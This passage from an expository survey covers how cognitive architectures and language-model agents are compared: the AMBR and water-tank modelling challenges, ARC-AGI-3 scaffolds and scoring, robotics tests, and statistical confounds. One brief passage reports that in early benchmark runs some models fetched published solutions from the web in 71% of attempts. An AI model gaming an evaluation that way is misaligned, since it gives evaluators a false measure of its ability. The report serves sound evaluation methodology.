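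A panel of experts raised two other problems. The workload questionnaire assumes that people can judge their own mental effort, and a stressful moment may have little effect on the rating unless it comes near the end. The organisers had also not recorded eye movements, so they could not tell what strategies people used. A model might get the right score by scanning the screen in a completely different way from people.

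Marshall and Bartels followed this up by tracking the eyes of 16 new participants, all experienced video-game players. Viewing strategies varied with the display and the level of demand. The researchers also compared the questionnaire with ACT-R's predictions of workload and with an index based on changes in pupil size. The three measures seemed to capture different aspects of workload, so a model that matches people's ratings may not match their actual effort.

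### A harder test for the same models

*The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Pew, 2019) describes AMBR's second experiment, which added a learning problem to the air traffic task. Pilots ask to change altitude, and the controller must learn from feedback which requests to accept. The right answer depends on the aircraft's size, its remaining fuel and the turbulence, each of which has two possible values.

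The experimenters sorted the eight possible combinations into "accept" and "reject" in three ways. In the easiest version, only one property mattered. In the second, one property gave the right answer with some exceptions. The third had no simple rule, so the controller had to memorise the answers. The controller also had to hand over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to neighbours during each ten-minute session. This made nine conditions, with ten people in each.

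The organisers again gave the modellers the human learning data and expected the models to fit that data fairly well. But this time they held back the results of a final test in which people had to transfer what they had learned. This was a better check on the models, because nobody could adjust a model to data they had not seen.

The team from George Mason University and Soar Technology reused its earlier air traffic model almost unchanged and added a concept-learning program that other work had already developed in Soar. Any success would therefore reflect the team's skill in combining these parts, as well as Soar and the program themselves. The comparison also changed some of the architectures, because it led teams to add category learning where it had been missing.

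### Dynamic Stocks and Flows

Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick, who had experience with AMBR and similar projects, concluded in *A Comparative Approach to Understanding General Intelligence* that many of the tasks had been badly suited to comparing architectures. A complicated task takes so much work to model that the result may reflect how diligent the modellers were. If the task requires little beyond the published human data, a team can also win by adjusting its model to those data, which favours flexible frameworks over those that limit what a modeller can do. The researchers wanted a task that was simple and fast to run, but whose behaviour over time was hard to predict.

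The task was Dynamic Stocks and Flows, in which a player controls the amount of water in a tank. In each of 100 rounds, the environment adds some water, and the player decides how much to add or remove. If the tank holds 4 gallons, the target is 6, and the environment is about to add 5, the player should remove 3. But the player doesn't know the inflow in advance.

Such problems are harder than they look. In an earlier experiment, graduate students at an elite university saw graphs of the water flowing into and out of a tank, and fewer than half could sketch how the level would change.

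Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2010), in *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI*, report the results of an open challenge based on this task. Entrants received human data from four conditions in which the inflow rose or fell smoothly, either in a straight line or along a curve. They then submitted models, which the organisers ran without changes in five new conditions:

- The inflow alternated between 1 and 5 gallons.
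- The inflow alternated in the same way, but with 1 gallon randomly added or subtracted.
- The inflow repeated the sequence 0, 4, 2, 6.
- The inflow rose steadily, and the player's decisions took effect after a delay of two rounds.
- The inflow rose steadily, and the delay was three rounds.

The organisers collected new data from 120 people while the entrants were still building their models. Each person did one of the three sequence conditions and one of the two delay conditions.

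Entrants were to predict people's behavior, including their mistakes and limitations, according to the challenge's website, Carnegie Mellon University's *Predicting Cognitive Performance in Open-ended Dynamic Tasks* (2009). A program that detected the alternating inflow and kept the tank at exactly 6 gallons would do the task perfectly but be a poor model of most players.

### How the challenge picked its winners

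The organisers scored nine models using two statistics. Root mean square error is the typical size of the gap between a model's result and a person's, with large gaps counting heavily. *R*² measures how closely the ups and downs of the two match, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. The organisers calculated both for each of the five conditions, ranked the models from 1 to 9 on each of the ten scores, and added up the ranks. David Reitter's model had the lowest total, so it was the best on this scoring. Models from Marc Halbrügge and a team led by Iglesias were also in the top three.

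The contest was close below first place. The winner's published ranks add up to 26, and those of the next three models add up to 39, 40 and 41. Only the top three were invited to present at a conference. In the condition with plain alternation, the third model ranked just ahead of the fourth on *R*², with 0.0076 against 0.0056. If these two values had been swapped, the fourth model would have taken third place.

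Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. With a delay of two rounds, the errors of the best five models ranged from 25,559.7 to 25,560.8 gallons. The overall winner came fifth and scored four points worse than the first-placed model, although their errors differed by only about one gallon, or 0.005%.

The tank should hold 6 gallons, but a few people were off by around 40 million gallons in some rounds, and one model had an error of more than 10³⁷ gallons. When decisions take effect late, a player who keeps correcting the level can make ever larger swings. A few runs like these can dominate an average.

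None of the models tracked individual people closely. The highest *R*² in any condition was 0.049, so the best model accounted for less than 5% of the variation in people's results. This is partly because the organisers compared single runs, and people differ a great deal. *R*² is also lower when a model makes the same swings as a person but one round later.

Without the new conditions, the model in sixth place would have won the challenge. It came first on both measures when the inflow simply alternated, but when the organisers added a gallon of noise, its error rose from about 2.4 gallons to almost a billion, the worst of all nine.

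### Three different best models

Lebiere and colleagues were not satisfied with these scores either, and looked for measures of how people and models did the task. They separated *control*, which is correcting the present gap between the water level and the target, from *prediction*, which is allowing for the water about to come in. Suppose the tank holds 8 gallons, the target is 6, and 5 more are on the way. A player who removes 2 gallons has corrected the present gap, while one who removes 7 has also predicted the inflow.

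They measured both abilities as correlations in the noisy alternation condition. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and a negative value means the player tends to do the opposite of what is needed.

| | Control | Prediction | Differences between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0 to 0.4 | Large |
| Reitter's model | Above 0.9 | Strongly negative | Small |
| Iglesias's model | About 0.7 | About 0.1 | None |
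| Halbrügge's model | Very high | Mostly negative | Largest of the three |

Reitter's winning model was better than people at control but much worse at prediction. It reacted to the latest gap, so when the inflow alternated, it always responded one step late. Iglesias's model came closest to the average person but behaved identically every time, while people varied widely.

The organisers then compared the first 25 rounds with the last 25 to measure learning. Most people improved at control, but their predictions were about as likely to get worse as to get better. Halbrügge's model matched this pattern most closely.

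Each of the three models was therefore the best by a different reasonable standard: overall fit, average behaviour, or learning and variety. Lebiere and colleagues concluded that a comparison should aim to explain how models perform instead of naming a winner. Their new measures are limited because the organisers chose them after seeing the data and applied them to only three of the nine models, in one of the five conditions.

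### From a model back to its architecture

The challenge ranked models, and a model includes everything its builders added to the architecture. One of the other entries, by David Peebles and Adrian Banks, used ACT-R, according to researchr's list of papers in the journal issue on the challenge. If it had won, the reason might have been ACT-R, or Peebles and Banks might have understood the task better than their rivals. Several teams would have to build models in each architecture to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the builders.

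Models from different architectures can turn out much the same. In another study of the water-tank task, Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick compared an ACT-R model with one based on recognition-primed decision-making, a theory that people decide by recognising a situation as similar to earlier ones. Different researchers had built the two models independently. Both models worked reasonably well, though less well than people, because they stored past experiences and reused them. They also had similar limitations.

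The researchers took this as a sign of a general design pattern that might apply to many models. It also means the task revealed little difference between the two approaches. In their earlier paper, Lebiere and colleagues argue that even a good fit to good data cannot show which architecture is right, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. An architecture may limit what a modeller can build, or it may merely disguise "the skill of the clever modeler". To help tell these apart, they required every entrant to explain in writing how the model worked, which some found difficult.

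## How are language-model agents compared in simulated worlds?

In the water-tank challenge, nobody could tell how much of a model's success came from its architecture and how much from its builders. Language-model agents raise a similar problem, but it is easier to study because researchers can put one trained model into several scaffolds, or several models into one scaffold, and run each combination in the same simulated world.

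### Connecting a model to a game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games for testing AI agents, shows what a scaffold has to do. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, each game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A turn goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold writes out the colour of every cell as text and sends it to the model, along with a record of earlier turns.
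2. The model replies with text that ends in an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move, or click on a cell by giving the coordinates.
3. The scaffold finds the action in the reply, passes it to the game and collects the new grid.

The model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They don't say what counts as winning.

The model keeps nothing between requests, so whatever it has learned about the game must be in the text it receives. This text soon becomes too long. The official scaffold originally kept 175,000 characters of history, enough for at most 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, and then dropped the oldest turns.

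Other scaffolds save important information outside the conversation. In the competition system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, each agent writes confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available after it starts a new conversation. The model's weights don't change during a game, so the agent can store what it learns only in the conversation and the files.

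A scaffold may also supply tools. The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs, turns the game state into Python variables, and a small open language model plays by writing and running code. The model could, for instance, compare two grids to find which cells a key press changed. The Duck won ARC Prize's first milestone award for the games, in a round that ended at the end of June 2026. Symbolica AI's Arcgentica instead divides the work among several copies of a model. One plans without touching the game, while others play and send back short summaries.

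A scaffold determines which parts an agent has and how they connect, so the same model in two different scaffolds counts as two architectures here.

### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet introduced the first ARC puzzles in 2019. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. Otherwise, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data. The puzzles therefore require only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

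In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

Keeping the test puzzles secret did not fully protect either set. When the Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model referred to the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Some competition entrants also trained their models on artificial puzzles, which leaves a model much less to work out during the test.

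ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that have no instructions. An agent has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The Foundation set up its own studio to make the games and used two checks that are unusual for a benchmark:

- *Novelty.* The developers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar.
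- *Luck.* An agent acting at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Opening levels, which teach the player the controls, can be easier. In the game ls20, the chance of winning the first level at random is 1 in 355.

These checks resemble two of the measures that Thórisson and colleagues wanted from a task theory: similarity between tasks and the chance of random success. The checks are not a task theory, because they don't predict which games a given agent will find hard.

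ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the Foundation's competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so a developer who studies the public games learns less about the test. The game world does not change until the agent acts. This keeps the focus on reasoning, but ARC-AGI-3 therefore cannot reveal the weakness that Thórisson and Helgason attributed to Soar, which is thinking slowly while the world changes.

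### Scoring by the number of actions

The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

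For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that needs *a* actions gets

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

and zero for a level it doesn't complete. The game score is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed. The total is the plain average over all games.

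Squaring the ratio penalizes extra actions heavily. If agent A finishes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline, it scores 25%. If agent B matches the baseline on the first three levels but never completes the other two, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Anyone who cares mainly about whether an agent finishes the game would rank A above B.

A score of 100% is also well above what most people achieve, partly because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester scored 48%.

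This rule does not penalize thinking time or running code, so an agent that has written its own copy of a game can try thousands of plans there before making a real move. The rule suits Chollet's interest in how much experience a learner needs, but it ignores the limits on computing that are central to Wang's definition of intelligence. The Foundation reports the money spent separately.

### Which scaffold should count?

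At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among commercial models on the semi-private games, with 0.50%. The Foundation tested all models with the same short prompt and no added tools, and kept custom scaffolds off the official leaderboard. It wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the ingenuity put into a special-purpose program around it.

An experiment supported this policy. Researchers designed scaffolds for three public games, and the Foundation then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University that lets the model search its history with code. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and choose sensible actions, so the format did not cause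 its failure without the scaffold. The Foundation concluded from the second game that success with an engineered scaffold does not carry over to unfamiliar games.

ARC Prize lists custom scaffolds separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results on the public games. Scores range from 5.2% for OpenClaw, an adapted general-purpose scaffold with memory and code, to 100% for Tycho, which can have a second agent build and test a program that imitates the game. These scores can't establish which scaffold is best, because the entries also use different language models and developers could study the games beforehand. ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which includes as much human knowledge of the games as possible, scored 95.3%.

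OpenAI challenged the policy in July by showing that the official scaffold was discarding its model's private reasoning after every move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a standardized method without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. A uniform scaffold treats every model alike, but it may suit one model's training better than another's, much as a shared input format can favour ONA over a neural network.

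ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results under two conditions. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's provider designed.

| Model (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
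| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, as well as the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The other Fable 5.2 score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness, but the score is too high to be the Standard result.

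If that reading is right, the winner depends on the scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two with the adapter. Scores with the adapter are also too close to the maximum to separate the best models. The Foundation says that solving ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI, since its games are predictable, closed worlds with fixed goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

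### One model in several scaffolds

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. With the official scaffold, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. OpenAI changed two settings to keep the model's private reasoning in the conversation and to summarize the conversation when it got too long, which is called *compaction*, instead of dropping old turns. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

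OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. It also reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so the relative importance of each is unclear. But ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games point the same way. They cover six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
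|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of the scaffold ranges from 36 to 80 points. Increasing reasoning effort makes a large difference when the model keeps losing its earlier reasoning, but hardly any when it doesn't. An evaluator who tested only the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters in these games.

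With the Standard harness, the model also did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the scaffold carries forward. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

Better memory also made the agent cheaper to run. At high effort, the run cost $40,705 with the Standard harness and $18,817 with the adapter. The adapter run still cost about $340 per game, while human testers cost roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

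A more elaborate scaffold had an even larger effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe this scaffold, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model decides which patches of colour are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the same 25 games.

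That figure is somewhat inflated. If the score on a game was below 80, the team reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. When scores vary between runs, keeping the better of two raises the average even if the higher setting doesn't help. The games were also public. Still, keeping the better result can hardly explain a rise from 13% to 95%.

Newer results also weaken the Foundation's conclusion that engineered scaffolds don't transfer. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware. But competitors may change the model as well as the scaffold. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It combined memory files, a compressed model and faster text generation, and one selected submission for each contest also used weights trained further by reinforcement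 learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

Agents other than language models can also compete, since the games need no English and a grid of numbers with a handful of actions is a fairly neutral interface. A small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen won a preview competition in 2025, scoring 12.58% on three hidden games. A program that mapped the game's states came second. A NARS or Soar agent could probably take part too if someone wrote a program to pick out the objects, but neither appears on the community leaderboard.

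### Several robots, several kinds of control

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, varied both the model and its connection to the world. They put language models in charge of simulated devices and robots, including a pendulum, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robotic arm. They compared four ways of controlling them:

- *Direct control.* The model chooses forces or small movements one step at a time.
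- *Programmatic control.* The model writes a program that reads the sensors and drives the motors.
- *Reinforcement learning.* The model sets up the training of a separate neural network, which then controls the robot.
- *Policy control.* The model gives high-level commands, such as "forward" or "turn", to a network that already knows how to move the robot.

On the researchers' combined scale, the models scored from 0.115 (Claude Opus 4) to 0.389 (Claude Mythos Preview). But the researchers conclude that the score depends as much on the robot's body and how it is controlled as on the model. When models controlled the arm directly, for example, the best one completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Models did far better with a ready-made network for moving the arm.

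The form of control also changed the ranking. In one game, the player had to keep a ball in the air with two flippers. When the models trained a network to play it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only one that consistently produced a competent player, although it did relatively poorly with the other forms of control.

A ready-made network makes the results harder to attribute, because it may account for most of the performance credited to the language model. Berman and colleagues checked this for the arm by running the network alone. It did better alone than under a language model's supervision, though the best supervisors came close and helped with tasks that the network could not do by itself.

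The researchers also paused the simulator while the model generated its response. Controlling the legged robots directly in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The results under direct control are therefore an upper limit on how well such agents could have performed without the pauses.

RoboColiseum, another simulated robotics test, used the same scaffold for four leading models. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra second with 75.99%. All four models did worse than a specialized robot controller at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

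The testers then removed parts of the scaffold one at a time, a method called *ablation*. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of earlier steps, the agent put blocks into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to measure this effect precisely. The 10-point drop from removing feedback is much larger than the 0.29-point difference between the top two models.

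### Ten tasks for a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November 2026 test that let models practise first. The firm, which evaluates AI models independently, gave each model control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. Artificial Analysis then scored it on ten new scenes per task, or 100 episodes in total, with different rooms, lighting and task details. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

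The model had to learn how to do each task with this robot and decide which lessons to write down. If it practises putting an object on a shelf, a note that the shelf is two metres to the left of the door will be useless in the next room, but code that finds a shelf and moves the hand to the right height may still work. The test therefore measures a form of transfer, and evaluators can read the notes to see what the agent took from its practice.

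A model's score on the new scenes can reflect both what it learned in practice and what it could already do. Comparing it with the same model's score without any notes would help separate the two. The score is also not a simple measure of progress since July, when Berman and colleagues found that no model could get a G1 to stand up from the floor by controlling its joints or writing a control program. The tasks are different, and the form of control alone can make the same model look capable or incapable.

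### Worlds made to order

People designed all of these tests, which is slow work. The ARC Prize Foundation needed a studio, hundreds of human testers and 414 candidate games to produce 135. New worlds may come faster from a *learned world model*, a neural network trained largely on video to predict what a scene will look like after each action.

Google DeepMind announced one such system, Genie 3, in August 2025. It turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move around in, at 24 frames per second. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the latest action, without a stored map or list of objects. DeepMind placed its game-playing agent SIMA in these worlds and gave it goals such as walking up to a particular object. Genie 3 received the agent's movements but not its goals. In November 2025, DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which is built around a Gemini language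 model and plays using the screen image and a virtual keyboard and mouse. The company reported that SIMA 2 could orient itself and follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen.

The main gain for comparing architectures is a practically unlimited supply of unfamiliar places. Developers cannot tailor an agent to a warehouse or a swamp that does not exist until the test begins, which avoids part of Xu and Ren's trap. An evaluator can also ask for the same swamp at night or in the rain. But the worlds are only partly new, because a generator trained on video tends to produce the kinds of scene common in video. A large language model that can process images may have learned from similar material, which would give it an advantage over a reasoner that starts with no knowledge.

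The generator's mistakes can also distort a comparison. Genie 3 kept its worlds consistent for only a few minutes and could reproduce details for about one minute after they went out of view. Suppose an agent sees a key on a table, explores for two minutes and comes back for it, but the generated world no longer includes the key. The agent wastes time on the return trip because it remembered the key, and an agent that forgot the key would not have made the trip. Such a world would be poorly suited to testing object permanence, as Animal-AI does, because objects may disappear while they are out of view.

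Scoring is also harder in a generated world, because it consists of images that a person or another model has to judge. A conventional simulator stores the position of every object, so it can check exactly whether the agent has reached the goal. Tests are also harder to repeat. Two agents that start from the same frame will act differently, and the generator may then produce a locked door for one and an open corridor for the other. An evaluator would need to test each agent in many worlds to average out such differences, and averaging would not remove an error that consistently favours one design.

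Worlds written as code avoid most of these errors because their rules are explicit and their objects stay where they are. Language models can already produce small worlds of this kind, as agents such as Schema's do when they write programs that imitate ARC-AGI-3 games. An evaluator could have a model write new games this way, then apply the Foundation's checks for novelty and luck before any agent plays them.

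## Was it the architecture that made the difference?

Bieger and colleagues write performance as *P*(*X*, *A*, *K*), where *X* is the task, *A* the fixed part of the system and *K* its knowledge at the time. The claim that one architecture is better than another is about *A* alone. In most experiments, *X* and *K* also differ, as do factors outside the formula, such as how long the researchers spent choosing settings. Any of these differences can raise a score even if the design is no better.

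| Rival cause | How it can raise a score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | One agent gets input that is easier to use | Run every agent with every form of input |
| Built-in knowledge | A designer or a data file supplies part of the answer | Give both agents the same knowledge, or use tasks that nobody has seen |
| Tuning effort | Researchers try more settings for their own agent | Allow each agent the same number of trial runs |
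| Training data and computing budget | One agent practises more or thinks for longer | Equalise the budgets, or report scores at several budgets |
| Luck | One agent happens to have a good run | Repeat the runs, and check how much identical runs differ |
| Scoring rule | The rule favours what one agent does well | Fix the rule in advance and publish the raw results |

### Two agents, two inputs, four runs

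Suppose researchers test agents A and B in a simulated warehouse. With prepared input, a person has turned each camera image into a list of objects and positions. With raw input, the agent gets the image itself. The scores are invented:

| | Prepared input | Raw input |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 180 | 90 |
| Agent B | 150 | 140 |

If A's developers test it on prepared input and compare its score with B's on raw input, A wins by 40 points. If both get raw input, B wins by 50. If both get prepared input, A wins by 30.

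Preparing the input adds 90 points to A's score but only 10 to B's. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*, and finding it takes all four runs. A researcher who lacked only B's score on prepared input, and assumed that B gained as much as A, would predict 230 instead of the actual 150.

Comparing the agents on raw input is the fairer test of which one could work alone in an unfamiliar building, while comparing them on prepared input is better for finding out which one plans well once it knows where things are. If A cannot work without preparation, some of its 180 points should be credited to the person who prepared the images.

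Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran a real version of this experiment with language models and scaffolds. Two of their models and two of their scaffolds produced these success rates on 63 command-line tasks:

| | OpenHands scaffold | PI scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but GPT's 19-task lead in PI is much harder to explain that way. One possible reason, based on the run records, is that PI sets no time limit on commands by default. Across two benchmarks, 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command to finish, but GPT set its own limits on most commands. PI is therefore the better scaffold for GPT but not for Claude.

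Rankings do not always change like this. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models in three scaffold settings on AI research tasks, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. But finding this out required running the combinations.

The quality of the connection matters as well as its format. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Anyone who wrote a quick adapter for a NARS agent and a careful one for a language model could get a gap of that size without learning anything about either design.

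### Knowledge, practice and budgets

The hand-chosen measurement ranges in Eberding and colleagues' pole-balancing experiment are a mild form of built-in knowledge. Language-model agents can get much more direct help. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a report of a subtler leak, in which a benchmark's official agent came with worked examples that overlapped the test questions.

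Hidden test data can prevent some of this. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US standards agency NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Hidden data prevents an agent from memorising the answers in advance, but a model trained on much of the internet still starts with far more information about kitchens and computers than a new Soar agent does.

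Nobody can remove that knowledge from a trained model, so a researcher who wants to compare scaffolds has to use the same model with each. Even then, the comparison may favor the scaffold the model was trained with. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained further on records from one scaffold lose as much as 29 points when they move to another.

Budgets are easier to measure than knowledge, but they can be set in money, actions or practice. Li and colleagues' GPT agent cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in another scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, where it scored eight points lower. Equalising spending may still leave the number of actions or the amount of practice unequal. Scores at several budgets are more informative than a score at one, since a slow learner such as MC-AIXI may overtake faster ones given enough time.

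### A ranking that depended on tuning

Two popular reinforcement-learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, try to stop any single update from changing an agent's behaviour too much. PPO is newer and usually scored higher. Researchers credited its *clipping* rule, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set range in one update.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, noticed that the standard PPO program also contained nine extra details, such as rescaling the rewards and cutting off extreme observations. The original paper on PPO barely described them, and the TRPO programs used for comparison lacked them. Engstrom and colleagues ran both algorithms with and without such extras. These are the average rewards for a simulated humanoid:

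| | Without extras | With extras |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 674 | 806 |
| TRPO | 586 | 1,030 |

The usual comparison used extras with PPO but not with TRPO, so PPO scored 220 points higher. When both had the extras, TRPO scored 224 points higher. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because each figure is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

The reversal occurred on only one of three simulated robots. On the other two, PPO stayed ahead when both algorithms had the extras, by 3,292 to 3,050 and by 2,513 to 2,466. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for the best set of extras for TRPO but used the standard set for PPO, so some of TRPO's lead may come from that search. Still, on all three robots, adding the extras could change the reward by more than switching algorithms did.

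Ordinary settings can matter even more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports that PPO averaged 2,790 on a hopping robot with a small neural network and 61 with a larger one. The larger network might have worked if the researchers had adjusted other settings to suit it. Three published implementations of TRPO also differed widely with the same network, averaging 1,939, 834 and 205 on another robot. A new design could look good simply because a researcher compared it with the weakest of these.

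Giving each agent the same number of tuning runs is a reasonable but imperfect control, because an architecture with two settings needs less searching than one with twenty. Researchers should also tune on tasks that are not in the final test, or the test will partly measure how well they fitted the settings to it.

### How much could be luck?

If an agent succeeds in 61 of 100 independent trials, each on a different task, its true success rate on such tasks could easily be higher or lower than 61%. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of trials. Here it is √(0.61 × 0.39/100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The Wilson method, a more careful calculation, gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 70%. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95%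 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simple method, which takes the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives nearly the same answer in this case, but it fails badly with few trials. After ten successes in ten trials, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple method for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

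The 100 trials must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks make 100 trials too, but they give less evidence of how an agent will perform on new tasks. An agent that cannot open doors will fail the door task ten times, and the last nine failures add little information.

A model from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows the size of the effect. Suppose tasks vary evenly in difficulty, from those the agent never solves to those it always solves. The variance of its success rate from task to task is then 1/12, and the average variance from one attempt to the next at the same task is 1/6. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each, the standard error is

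√((1/12 + 1/(6*K*)) / *n*)

For 100 tasks tried once each, this gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. For ten tasks tried ten times each, it gives 10 points. Even unlimited attempts at the ten tasks would only reduce it to about 9 points, because more attempts don't show how the system would do on other tasks. Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, with ten scenes for each of ten tasks, falls between the two designs.

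Repeats instead show how consistently an agent performs the tasks in the test. Executive Gov reports that NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the success rate on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the rate on similar questions in general. Comparisons of architectures are nearly always meant to measure generalized accuracy.

Giving both agents the same tasks helps, because the researcher can then compare them task by task. Suppose A solves 61 of 100 tasks and B solves 53. If A alone solved 11 tasks and B alone solved 3, Miller's formula for paired results puts A's lead between about 1 and 15 points. If the totals are the same but A alone solved 29 and B alone solved 21, the interval runs from −6 to 22 points, so B may be the better agent.

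### Running the same agent again

Most published scores for language-model agents come from one run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 configurations ten times each on 500 software faults. The best and worst scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs still differed when they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, because small variations in the computation remained. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and ended with different solutions.

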